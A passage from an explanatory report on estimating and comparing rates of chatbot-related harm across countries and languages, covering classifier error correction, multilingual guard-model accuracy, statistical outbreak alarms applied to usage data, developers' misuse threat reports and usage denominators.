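The correction needs error rates for the population it is applied to. In the example, a developer might measure 90% sensitivity in English and assume the same for the second language, where the true figure is 50%. The corrected prevalence for the second language would then be 0.083%, which is 44% below the true value. This makes the comparison between languages worse than no correction would, since the raw figures differed by only about a third. The gap widens because the correction subtracts the false alarms, which both languages shared, but does not fully account for the cases missed in the second language.

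An error in the assumed specificity can push the estimated prevalence to zero or below. If the developer believed that specificity was 99.8% when it was really 99.95%, it would expect false alarms on 0.2% of users. The detector flagged only 0.185%, so the formula would give a negative prevalence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) follows the common convention of setting such results to zero. The developer would then report no cases among a million users when there were 1,500.

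The formula also becomes unstable when its divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With 10% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the divisor is 0.05, so a change of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by 20 points. If a weak detector flags nothing, the formula has no flags to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions.

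Measuring the error rates takes a lot of work because the harm is rare. If the detector flags none of 1,000 conversations that people have confirmed are harmless, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. Sensitivity is even harder to measure, since a random sample of 100,000 users would contain only about 150 true cases. A developer would need samples like these in every language it wanted to compare.

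Dobi and colleagues reduce the work by sampling high-risk content more heavily and giving it less weight in the total. They check the labels on a random part of the same sample, so the error rates apply to what users saw. One daily sample can provide figures for many countries. But their basic correction assumes error rates are roughly the same across items, so a correction for one country would need label checks on content from that country.

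Another way is to narrow the search first. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looks for harm to pregnant women and fetuses in police reports of car crashes, where it appears in about one report in a thousand. The study applies the correction only to reports picked out by an initial search. Cases were about a thousand times more common among these reports, so false alarms no longer vastly outnumber true cases. A chatbot company could do the same with conversations that mention death or self-harm. But the initial search would have to work equally well in every language, because the correction cannot recover cases the search missed.

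A comparison may be inconclusive even when the detector's error rates are good. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrects the results of two experimental conditions separately, then subtracts one from the other. Because the error rates were uncertain, the difference could be anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points, so the study could not determine which condition had the higher rate. A comparison between two countries with small validation samples could easily be inconclusive for the same reason.

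### How accuracy varies by language

Tests on open models have found differences in sensitivity as large as those in the example. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in 11 languages on statements that native-speaking experts had written or checked. Some statements were hateful but contained no slurs or swearing. Others were harmless but resembled hate speech, such as replies that quoted a hateful remark to criticise it. The table shows results for two guard models, which are language models trained to detect unsafe content.

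| Language | Hate missed by PolyGuard | Hate missed by Qwen3Guard 8B | False alarms by PolyGuard | False alarms by Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.7% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 26.2% |
| Spanish | 4.3% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 30.5% |
| Mandarin | 5.7% | 24.3% | 61.2% | 23.0% |
| Arabic | 15.9% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 28.7% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 40.0% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 19.9% |

Qwen3Guard caught 91.4% of the hateful statements in English and 36.6% in Arabic. If these rates held in real conversations, equally common hate would produce about 2.5 times as many correct flags in English as in Arabic. The false alarm rates in the two languages were almost the same, so a developer that checked only for false alarms would not notice how much more hate the model missed in Arabic. Hindi in Latin script had the lowest false alarm rate in the table, although the model missed more than three quarters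 of the hate.

Larger models did not always close the gap. Sabadin and colleagues measured how reliably each model scored hateful statements above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average for nine languages rose from 0.65 with Qwen3Guard's smallest version to 0.81 with the 8B version, but Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and Hindi in Latin script stayed at 0.54.

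The harmless statements in the test were deliberately confusing, so false alarms would be much rarer in ordinary conversations. The guard models were built to judge requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Suicidal users also express themselves differently from people posting hate. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety detection systems.

Results for African languages are similar. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a chatbot's replies had broken a written policy. They scored the models' answers by F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and has a maximum of 100. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored 97 when the policy and conversation were both in English, 85 when only the conversation was in one of ten African languages, and 78 when both were. The African-language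 versions came from Google Translate. The researchers discarded poor translations, but remaining errors may explain some of the drop.

Training can narrow these gaps. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes guard models trained separately for each of ten Indian languages. Their accuracy on users' messages ranged from 83.6% to 85.1%, compared with 86.4% for the English model. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) also found that chatbots' own safeguards were only slightly weaker outside English, although this varied with the type of harm. Large differences therefore seem to depend on the detector and its training. A developer could have good detectors in many languages, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the detectors' error rates.

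Some of the differences between languages in published tests may also be due to chance. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), a guard model matched human labels for all the Korean examples, 86% of the Bengali and Telugu ones, and 70% of the Swahili ones. There were only 50 examples per language, so the true figure for Swahili could be from about 56% to 81%. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a detector with the same 10% error rate in ten languages. With 100 test cases per language, the best and worst languages still appeared to differ by about 9 percentage points on average. They recommend around 200 cases per language to detect a real gap of 10 points, and 800 for a gap of 5.

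A single accuracy figure for each language can hide differences within it. For example, many people mix languages in one message. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan, 2026) compared English statements with versions of the same content in a mixture of Tamil and English. A hate speech detector tuned on English made a different decision in 26.5% of the pairs. Its false positive rate rose from 6.9% in English to 10.4% in the mixed versions, and the share of statements it sent for human review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%.

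Differences in dialect cause similar errors. Sabadin and colleagues cite research from 2019 in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive when they were written in African American English. A developer could make the same kind of mistake within English if it measured a classifier's error rates on standard American English and applied them to Nigeria or India.

Evidence on mental health is thinner. The review *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation* found that research relies heavily on English text, mainly from Reddit and X. In a rare direct comparison, *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained to recognise high-risk calls to Lebanon's national suicide helpline, using Arabic transcripts and English translations of the same calls. The main Arabic model caught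 66.7% of the high-risk calls, and the main English model caught 88.9%. Only 18 test calls were high-risk, so the gap is four calls, and the two results came from different base models. The results still suggest that translating conversations before classifying them may help.

*Lost without translation* (2025) supports this. It collected 247 phrases in 11 languages that people in India use to describe their moods, and tested whether software could group them into depression, normal mood and two forms of mania. The software scored close to zero using embeddings of the original phrases. It scored 0.60 after machine translation into English, almost the same as after human translation. Anthropic Insights may avoid part of this problem because it groups English summaries rather than the original text.

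### Whether one case definition works everywhere

The examples so far assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a true case. If people in two countries express the same condition differently, a single definition may cover a larger share of cases in one country than in the other, even when the detector makes no mistakes.

Clinicians widely use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which divides suicidal thinking into five levels: a wish to be dead, general thoughts of suicide, thoughts of a method, some intention to act, and a specific plan with the intention to carry it out. Operators of the Lebanese helpline use the scale during calls, and Ma and colleagues used their answers to label the transcripts. The upper levels describe fairly concrete facts, such as having a plan, that mean the same thing in any language.

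A chatbot company has less information than a helpline, because helpline operators ask callers about each level, while a detector can analyze only what users choose to write. Ma and colleagues note that how people speak about suicide depends on religious and social taboos, which vary from place to place. OpenAI's user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent. Where open talk of suicide is shameful, more users may only hint at it, which would lower the figure even if users were no safer.

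Including implicit signs would capture more of these users, but would probably also cause more errors. In the Lebanese study, the main models were better at recognising thoughts involving a method, intention or plan than the two milder levels. A company could publish two figures for each country, a narrow one that excludes implicit signs and a broad one that includes them. If two countries differed on the narrow figure but not on the broad one, differences in how people express suicidal thoughts would be a likely explanation.

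Judgments about psychosis and emotional attachment depend more on local norms. Psychiatrists do not usually treat a belief as a delusion if it is ordinary in the person's culture or religion, so a message about spirits or curses may be a symptom in one place and unremarkable in another. OpenAI defines concerning attachment partly as attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. Family obligations and the amount of time people normally spend alone differ between societies.

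Clinicians may disagree too. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians from a network whose members have practised in 60 countries. When clinicians rated whether the model's replies were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. They were rating replies, not users' symptoms, but symptoms are unlikely to be much easier to judge from text. In the hate speech tests that Sabadin and colleagues used, French annotators labelled 55% of the supposedly harmless statements as hateful. With that much disagreement, a detector's measured accuracy depends heavily on whose labels count as correct.

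Giving a detector the local rule may help. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote safety rules based on regulations and policy documents from 13 jurisdictions and tested guard models on requests that broke them. Given the relevant rule, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B caught 94% of the simple requests and 72% of those disguised as professional enquiries. Qwen3Guard 8B, which judged the requests without the rule, caught 44% and 4%. The two models also differ in size and training, so the rule may explain only part of the gap. The language of the rule can matter too. In the tests by Abdullahi and colleagues, 11 of the 15 models judged conversations in African languages better when the policy stayed in English.

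Local rules make detection more relevant to each country but make comparisons harder, because each country counts something different. For suicide, a shared definition based on the concrete levels of the Columbia scale seems workable, with local clinicians supplying examples of how people express each level. A developer could test it by having clinicians in several countries label the same translated conversations. If Brazilian clinicians counted twice as many cases as Japanese clinicians, the developer would know that part of any difference between the two countries' figures came from the definition.

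## How can a new or growing harm be noticed in aggregate usage data?

A developer that counts a harm every week has to decide which increases to investigate. Counts vary by chance and with the seasons, and they jump when the developer changes its product. Health agencies have the same problem with disease reports, and they use statistical alarms to flag increases worth investigating.

### Comparing this week with what was expected

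The UK Health Security Agency runs a method called the Flexible Farrington Algorithm every week. It predicts this week's count of a disease, usually from the previous five years, and raises an alarm if the actual count is surprisingly high. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* sets out the model, which in words is:

**log(expected count) = starting level + trend × week number + seasonal effect**

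For a chatbot, the count could be the number of conversations in Brazil that a classifier flags as fraud. The seasonal effect would cover yearly patterns, such as scams around tax deadlines. If the number of users changes quickly, the developer can add the logarithm of total conversations to the right-hand side, so the model predicts flags per conversation.

Cases of a disease often come in clusters, so weekly counts vary more than independent events would. The model allows for this extra variation when it sets the alarm threshold. In the agency's version, a week without an outbreak has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold. The result is an exceedance score:

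**exceedance score = (observed − expected) / (threshold − expected)**

A score of 1 or more raises an alarm. Suppose the model expects 100 fraud flags and the variance is twice the mean, which puts the threshold at about 140. A week with 130 flags scores 0.75 and raises no alarm, while a week with 150 scores 1.25 and raises one. The algorithm also gives less weight to past weeks with unusually high counts, because an old outbreak would otherwise raise the expected count and hide the next one.

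ChatGPT is only four years old and has changed a great deal, so five years of comparable data do not exist. Health officials had a similar problem with COVID-19. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the algorithm that produced daily alerts for 316 English local authorities from a 42-day baseline. Some US CDC methods use even less history, with a default baseline of seven periods, according to *Comparing malaria early detection methods in a declining transmission setting*.

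Any model with a trend can miss a harm that grows steadily. If fraud flags rise by 5% every week, the fitted trend includes that growth, so each new count looks normal. Simms and colleagues therefore reported the estimated growth rate alongside the alerts, and a developer would need to do the same.

Detecting a harm early also requires frequent counts, and *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* advises against using monthly data for this purpose. The monthly sample of 100,000 messages behind OpenAI's public statistics would be too infrequent and too small. If 0.05% of messages showed signs of suicidal thoughts, the sample would contain about 50 of them across 150 countries, an average of one for every three. To raise alarms by country, a developer has to run its classifiers on most or all of its traffic.

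### Catching small increases that last

A threshold for single weeks works poorly for a modest rise that persists. Cumulative-sum charts, which engineers first used to monitor factory production, add up the excess from week to week:

**new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + z − k)**

Here z is the week's excess over the expected count, measured in standard deviations, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often 0.5. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, often 4 or 5. A run of low weeks returns the total to zero, so old excesses do not keep counting toward an alarm.

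In the fraud example, the standard deviation is about 14. If the count rises from 100 to 115 and stays there, z is about 1.06, so the total grows by 0.56 a week and passes 4 in the eighth week. A count of 115 is below the single-week threshold of 140. A developer could use the threshold for sudden harms, such as a new scam template that spreads within days, and the cumulative sum for slower ones, such as a gradual increase in users' emotional dependence on a chatbot.

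### Comparing one country with the rest

Both methods compare a country with its own past. Drug-safety agencies more often compare one product with the others, because they hold large databases of reported side effects but do not know how many patients took each drug. They ask whether a side effect makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than of the reports for all other drugs. The same calculation works with countries in place of drugs:

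| | Flagged as fraud | Not flagged | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 40 | 19,960 | 20,000 |
| All other countries | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

**PRR = (40 / 20,000) / (1,000 / 1,000,000) = 0.2% / 0.1% = 2**

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.7. *An Updated 16-Year Pharmacovigilance Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Safety Profiles*, a study of three antibiotics, treats a lower limit above 1 as a possible signal, so this country's result would count as one. Many drug studies instead use the reporting odds ratio, which compares odds rather than shares. Because this harm is so rare, the odds ratio is 2.002, almost the same as the ratio of shares.

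Ratios become erratic when counts are small. If a country would normally have 0.1 flagged conversations in a week, a single case gives a ratio of 10. Shrinkage pulls such results back towards 1 by adding half a case to both the observed and the expected count. *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents* uses these formulas:

**expected = country's conversations × all fraud flags / all conversations**

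**information component (IC) = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]**

**lower limit of IC = IC − 3.3 / √(observed + 0.5) − 2 / (observed + 0.5)^1.5**

An IC of 0 means that the country has as many flags as expected, and an IC of 1 means roughly twice as many. In the example, the expected count is 20,000 × 1,040 / 1,020,000, or 20.4. The IC is log₂(40.5 / 20.9), or 0.95, and its lower limit is 0.43, equivalent to a ratio of about 1.35. Because the lower limit is above 0, the result still counts as a signal. In the example with one case and 0.1 expected, shrinkage cuts the ratio from 10 to 2.5, and the lower limit is far below 0. Many studies also require a minimum number of cases. *Venous Thromboembolism and Bleeding with Temozolomide-, Bevacizumab-, and Nitrosourea-Based Therapy in Glioma* requires three, and treats even a positive signal as a hypothesis to investigate rather than a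 measure of risk.

Unlike the agencies, a developer knows how many conversations took place, but it may sometimes do better to use their method and divide by all flagged conversations. Suppose 40 of the country's 200 flags are for fraud, compared with 1,000 of 10,000 elsewhere. Fraud's share of flags is 20% in the country and 10% elsewhere, so the ratio is again 2. If the detector worked half as well in the local language for every type of harm, the country would have 20 fraud flags out of 100, and the ratio would still be 2. But the country's fraud rate per conversation would fall from 0.2% to 0.1%, the same as elsewhere, so comparing those rates would no longer show a difference.

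Measuring each harm as a share of all flags cancels out weak detection in a language, provided that the weakness affects all types of harm about equally. But a country where every harm is twice as common would look normal. A harm's share also changes when other categories change. If a country had 40 fraud flags and 160 other flags, and the other flags fell to 60, fraud would rise from 20% to 40% of the total without any extra fraud cases.

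### Why thousands of comparisons produce false alarms

A developer that checks for 50 categories of harm in 150 countries each week makes 7,500 comparisons. If each has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, the developer should expect 75 false alarms a week. The agency's stricter rate of 0.5% would still produce about 37. At the 1% rate, if ten harms were growing and the system caught eight of them, eight of the 83 alarms would be correct, a positive predictive value of about 10%.

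Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes monitoring much weaker in small countries. The table assumes that 0.1% of conversations are normally flagged and that counts vary only by chance. The last column shows the count needed to keep false alarms to about one a week across all 7,500 comparisons.

| Conversations in the country | Expected flags | Count needed at a 1% false alarm rate | Count needed for about one false alarm a week |
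|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 (5 times expected) | 7 (7 times expected) |
| 20,000 | 20 | 32 (1.6 times) | 39 (about twice) |
| 400,000 | 400 | 448 (1.12 times) | 476 (1.19 times) |

The country with 40 flags barely passes the stricter test. Where only one flag is expected, a harm could triple or quadruple without raising a credible alarm. Real counts vary more than assumed in the table, so the true thresholds would be higher. Where data are very sparse, the Farrington method sets the exceedance score to zero, so no alarm can occur.

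Large countries have the opposite problem, because trivial differences become statistically significant. If a classifier wrongly flags an extra 0.02% of conversations in one language, a country with 400,000 conversations gets 80 extra flags. This would raise its total from 400 to 480, which would exceed the threshold every week. Comparing the country with its own past would cancel out this constant error.

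A developer can also reduce false alarms by investigating only when the same comparison exceeds the 1% threshold two weeks in a row. If chance variation in one week is unrelated to the next, the 75 false alarms fall to fewer than one, but investigations start a week later. Simms and colleagues used a similar rule, rating an area red if its count passed the threshold on at least two of the latest 14 days. They also rated an area red if its count was above the expected level on 12 of those days, even if it never passed the threshold.

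### When the product changes and the harm does not

Changes in measurement are a harder source of false alarms to deal with than chance, because their size, unlike that of chance variation, is not predictable. The English COVID-19 system at first adjusted for the number of tests. When secondary schools began regular rapid testing on 8 March 2021, the number of tests surged and the share that were positive fell. About a week later, testing dropped back, the positive share rose, and more areas turned red. Simms and colleagues attribute this to the swings in testing. When they removed the adjustment and used case numbers alone, one example area went from red back to green.

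A chatbot company could cause the same artefact with a free trial. Suppose a country has 1,000 flags among a million conversations. A free trial for students adds two million conversations, nearly all about homework, and the flagged share falls from 0.1% to 0.033%. When the trial ends, the share triples, although the number of flags has not changed. Monitoring only the number of flags would avoid this false alarm but would cause another whenever ordinary use grew. Plotting both the count and the rate makes the cause easier to see.

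A classifier update can change the number of flagged conversations. If sensitivity rises from 50% to 75%, true flags increase by half with no change in harm. The developer can measure the effect by running the old and new classifiers on the same conversations for a few weeks, and then adjust the earlier counts. It has to do this separately for each language, because an update that improves detection in Indonesian but not in English would look just like a new harm confined to Indonesia.

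Model releases are harder to handle because a new model may really behave worse. An analyst could add a step to the baseline at the release date, but the step would absorb any real increase that began that day. Releasing the model to a random half of users first would separate its effect from other changes, since both halves experience the same events and the same classifiers are applied to both. A higher flagged share in the half with the new model would then point to the model or to how people use it.

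### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, the best-known attempt to detect illness from usage data, estimated influenza activity from people's searches. According to *Social media*, Google compared 50 million common search queries with CDC data on doctor visits and built a model from the 45 that matched best. Early estimates were reportedly 97% accurate. Google expanded the service to 29 countries, hoping to provide estimates during the two weeks before official figures appeared.

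The model then missed the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic in the United States, and Google recalibrated it. In the 2012–13 season, it put the peak three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness* reports that it overestimated that peak by more than 140%, which would make its estimate at least 2.4 times the official figure. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

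One explanation is that news coverage led healthy people to search for flu. AI companies should expect the same after a widely reported suicide involving a chatbot, when many users may raise the subject out of curiosity or concern. A model that reads whole conversations can distinguish some of these users from people in danger, which a count of search terms could not.

Overfitting was another weakness. According to *Survey data and human computation for improved flu tracking*, Google chose from over 50 million search terms but had little more than 1,000 CDC data points to check them against. With so many candidates, some terms will match past flu seasons by coincidence. A developer would run the same risk if it searched thousands of clusters for those that had risen before a few known incidents and then used them as warning signs.

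*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the project's reputation as a case of big-data hubris is probably undeserved, partly because the most cited study of its errors followed an anomalous season. Still, those errors came to light because the CDC continued to collect reports from doctors. Most AI harms have no independent count in any country, so a developer's estimate could be 140% too high for years without anyone noticing.

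### When people cause the harm on purpose

The statistical methods assume that cases are mostly separate events, or that they cluster in ways that can be learned from past data. Deliberate misuse often breaks this assumption. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false stories. A developer who counted accounts would see an outbreak of 29 cases. In another operation, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, a single account produced content for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The developer would count this operation as one case, although its content was aimed at audiences on six continents.

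Epidemiologists have a milder version of this problem when a laboratory sends several reports about one patient, and they merge the duplicates before counting. A developer can similarly link accounts that belong to one operation. But this usually takes an investigation, so someone must already have noticed the misuse.

Cases of misuse vary in severity far more than the counts suggest. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacker used Claude to attack European political parties and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. In October 2026, OpenAI reported a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign, rated 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale. They were the first that OpenAI considered high-impact, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*. A single hacker or a handful of propagandists would not noticeably change a weekly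 total. For a disease such as polio, public health officials investigate every case rather than waiting for a rise. Developers can likewise review each suspected case of the most dangerous misuse and use statistical alarms for common harms.

The disease comparison fails most clearly when people respond to being stopped. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. A fall in flagged requests after a company tightens its safeguards may therefore mean that the harm has moved somewhere the company cannot see.

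Enforcement can also raise the count. After banning an operation, Anthropic often builds automated detectors for that operation's characteristic behaviour. These would flag similar activity that previously went unnoticed, so the recorded count for a region could rise just after Anthropic removed the main offender there.

### How developers first noticed misuse

Developers' threat reports offer some evidence on whether aggregate data reveals deliberate misuse in practice. Anthropic states how it found each of the nine influence operations covered in its September 2026 report.

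| How Anthropic found the operation | Cases | Where or who |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tip | 2 | Central African Republic (tip from the investigators All Eyes on Wagner); Kenya (tip from OpenAI) |
| "Internal detections" | 2 | Election manipulation in Malaysia; Russian state media |
| Internal investigations | 5 | The French agency; Iranian state bodies; Bangladesh; an exiled Iranian opposition group; the United Arab Emirates |
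| Aggregate usage data | 0 | None |

These labels are vague. "Internal detections" could mean a classifier flagging one conversation or a tool that groups many, and something must have prompted any internal investigation. Aggregate data may therefore have contributed to some of the seven cases without an outside tip.

Anthropic found the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 through automated safeguards and investigations, according to its analysis of those accounts. Its *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's sources of leads as detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, but does not give the number of cases from each.

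OpenAI reveals less about how it first notices misuse. Its February 2026 report describes seven operations and credits Meta with the lead for one, a Russian-linked campaign in Africa. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how an investigation into AI-generated social media posts led to a fake think tank. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), also from OpenAI, covers two groups of accounts but doesn't explain how the company first noticed them.

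The clearest published example of misuse found in aggregate data is still the spam network that Tamkin and colleagues found by clustering conversations in 2024. The threat reports don't show how rare such discoveries are, because companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it selects the most notable and novel activity. This favours sophisticated operations that investigators pursued for months over the repetitive, high-volume abuse that clustering finds most easily.

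Outside tips also have a regional bias. All Eyes on Wagner investigates Russian activity in Africa, and its work exposed the operation in the Central African Republic that used Claude to help produce propaganda for a local radio station. A similar operation in a country that no such group watches would be less likely to prompt a tip. If that country also has few users, the operation is unlikely to raise a statistical alarm either.

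## How many people in each country are exposed?

To turn a count of harms into a rate, an analyst divides it by a measure of exposure, such as the number of users or conversations. Developers know how much people use their products but publish little of this data by country. Outsiders mostly rely on three measures, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which count different things and sometimes give very different results.

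### What to divide by

In the hypothetical week below, a chatbot company records 300 harmful conversations in each country, all with different users.

| Denominator | Country A | Country B | Cases per million in A | Cases per million in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working-age residents | 10 million | 20 million | 30 | 15 |
| Users | 1 million | 500,000 | 300 | 600 |
| Conversations | 2 million | 5 million | 150 | 60 |
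| Messages | 20 million | 25 million | 15 | 12 |
| Hours of use | 1 million | 1 million | 300 | 300 |

Harm appears twice as common in country A as in country B when measured per resident, but half as common when measured per user. Users in B start ten conversations a week, compared with two in A. They have five times as many conversations but only twice as much harm, so each conversation in B is less likely to be harmful. The rate of harm per hour of use is the same in both countries.

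The right measure depends on what the figure is for. A health ministry deciding how many counsellors to train needs cases per resident. A developer checking whether its model gives worse replies in one language needs cases per message, ideally counting only messages on the relevant subject. For emotional dependence, which builds up over weeks, cases per user make more sense. Cases per hour of use might be even better, but none of the three measures is based on hours.

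Rates per user and per message can diverge. Search Engine Journal, citing OpenAI's data, reports that people send about 50% more messages a day after six months on ChatGPT. If the risk per message stays the same, a user's daily risk rises by about half over that time. A country where most users are new would look safer per user than one where people have used the product for years, and would then seem to get worse as its users sent more messages.

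Companies also have to decide who counts as a user. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* counts people who sent a message in the seven days before the start of each month. The January figure therefore covers 25 to 31 December, when schools and many offices in some countries are closed. A longer window includes more occasional users. Suppose a million people use a product in a month and 1,000 people come to harm. The rate is 100 per 100,000 if the company divides by all the month's users, but 167 per 100,000 if it divides by the 600,000 who used the product in one particular week.

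Conversations and messages also vary in how much work they cover, especially now that AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. In June, Anthropic (2026) compared how people used its products to write blog posts and articles. The median conversation in its chat products took 13 exchanges, while the median session in Claude Code contained one human prompt. If the chat products and Claude Code had the same number of harms and produced the same number of blog posts, a rate per user message would make Claude Code look about 13 times as risky. This would distort comparisons between a country with many programmers and one with few.

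### Anthropic's AI Usage Index

Anthropic publishes an index of Claude use by country, which Anthropic (2026) defines as:

**AI Usage Index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age population**

An index of 1 means that people in a country use Claude as much as expected for its population. Anthropic calculated the August 2025 values from a random sample of a million conversations on free and Pro accounts. The United States had 21.6% of the use and an index of 3.62. India had the second-largest share, 7.2%, but an index of only 0.27 because of its large population.

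These figures imply that the United States has about 6% of the working-age population used in the index (21.6 / 3.62). It has only about 4% of the world's people, so Anthropic apparently leaves out countries where Claude is unavailable, such as China. An index of 1 is therefore the average for the countries Anthropic serves, not for the world.

Multiplying a country's index value by its rate of harm per conversation lets us compare harm per resident across countries. Israel had the highest value, 7.00, and Nigeria's was 0.2. If conversations were equally likely to be harmful in both countries, Israel would have 35 times as many harmful conversations per working-age resident. The index doesn't measure total use, so if Claude use doubled everywhere, every country's value would stay the same, although the number of harms might double.

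Anthropic ranks only countries with at least 200 conversations in the sample. With 200 conversations, chance alone can move a country's index by about 14% either way, which is tolerable for measuring use. A sample that size would be too small to measure harm, because a harm that occurs in one conversation in a thousand would probably not appear in it.

The values can change quickly. Israel's fell from 7.00 to 4.90 in the next release, based on November 2025 data, while the US value rose slightly to 3.69, according to the blog post *Claude AI Usage by Country* (2026). *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia ranked first by July 2026, with a value above six. Israel's first value came from about 10,900 conversations, so its sampling error is only about 2%, too small to explain a 30% fall. People in Israel may have used Claude less relative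 to other countries, or one of the two weeks may have been unusual.

Until June 2026, each edition covered only seven days. Anthropic (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% of conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. A single week can therefore understate normal use in countries that are on holiday. Anthropic now samples conversations every day, which should reduce this problem. Use was also less evenly spread across countries in the February data, with the top 20 accounting for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%.

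### What OpenAI publishes by country

OpenAI Signals, the public dataset on ChatGPT use, at first gave little more than a ranking for most countries. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) introduced the first country-by-country data on how people use ChatGPT. It ranked 144 countries by messages per person and, for 126 of them, estimated the share of messages that involve images or other media. The data cover only individual plans, from Free to Pro, and exclude countries where OpenAI does not operate or has too little data.

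OpenAI does not publish the number of messages behind each rank, and an analyst cannot use a rank as a denominator. The difference in use between neighbouring ranks can be small or large. In Anthropic's August 2025 figures, which do show amounts, first-placed Israel was 53% above second-placed Singapore, while third-placed Australia was 1% above New Zealand. A country can also climb the ranking without any growth in use. Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose the most in the second quarter of 2026, but the ranks don't show how much ChatGPT use grew there, if at all.

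The population figures can distort the ranking too. OpenAI divides messages by World Bank population estimates, according to its data dictionary for version 1.0. These estimates apparently cover all ages, although OpenAI's sample excludes users under 18. Suppose the average adult sends the same number of messages in two countries, but adults make up 80% of the population in one and 50% in the other. The younger country would have 37.5% fewer messages per person. Anthropic and Microsoft largely avoid this problem by dividing by the population aged 15 to 64.

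Signals has no category for harm, but its topics can help to measure exposure to some harms. Sexual deepfakes, for example, depend on image generation, which Signals counts under media. Media made up 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide in the second quarter of 2026 and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia, so a message in either country was at least 28% more likely to involve media than a message worldwide. The category also includes analysing images, so it is a rough denominator for deepfakes.

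Anyone combining Signals with a count of harms would need to check that both cover the same accounts. According to OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, the Signals data up to December 2025 exclude banned and deactivated accounts, deleted conversations, and users who opted out of having their messages used for training. A count of harms would probably include many of these. Suppose users who opted out send 20% of the messages in one country and 5% in another. If the harm count included them but the denominator did not, the first country's harm rate would appear about 19% higher than the second's even if the true rates were equal.

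### How Microsoft estimates the number of AI users

Microsoft's AI User Share estimates the proportion of people aged 15 to 64 who use any of 19 AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe how Microsoft's AI for Good Lab calculates it, mainly from records of Windows computers:

**AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of population with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor**

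For the first term, the researchers check which users visited one of the AI products. They count only people who used their device for at least 90 minutes in the month, since someone who rarely uses the device may do most of their browsing elsewhere.

The second term adjusts for people without a computer. The researchers divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share to get the total number of PCs and tablets, then divide that total by the working-age population. Because some countries have more devices than people, they rescale the result so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1.

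This rescaling raises the figures for poor countries. If the lowest country has 2 devices per 100 people and the 90th percentile is 100, a country with 10 would get a factor of (0.10 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) × 0.9 + 0.1, or about 0.17, which is 73% higher than its actual device ratio. Misra and colleagues set the minimum at 0.1 because they thought the estimates would otherwise be unrealistically low. That may be reasonable, but the estimates then depend partly on the chosen minimum as well as on observed use.

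The third term adds people who use AI on their phones. The researchers multiply the desktop estimate by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. If that ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, they use the regional average instead. Then they subtract people they would otherwise count twice.

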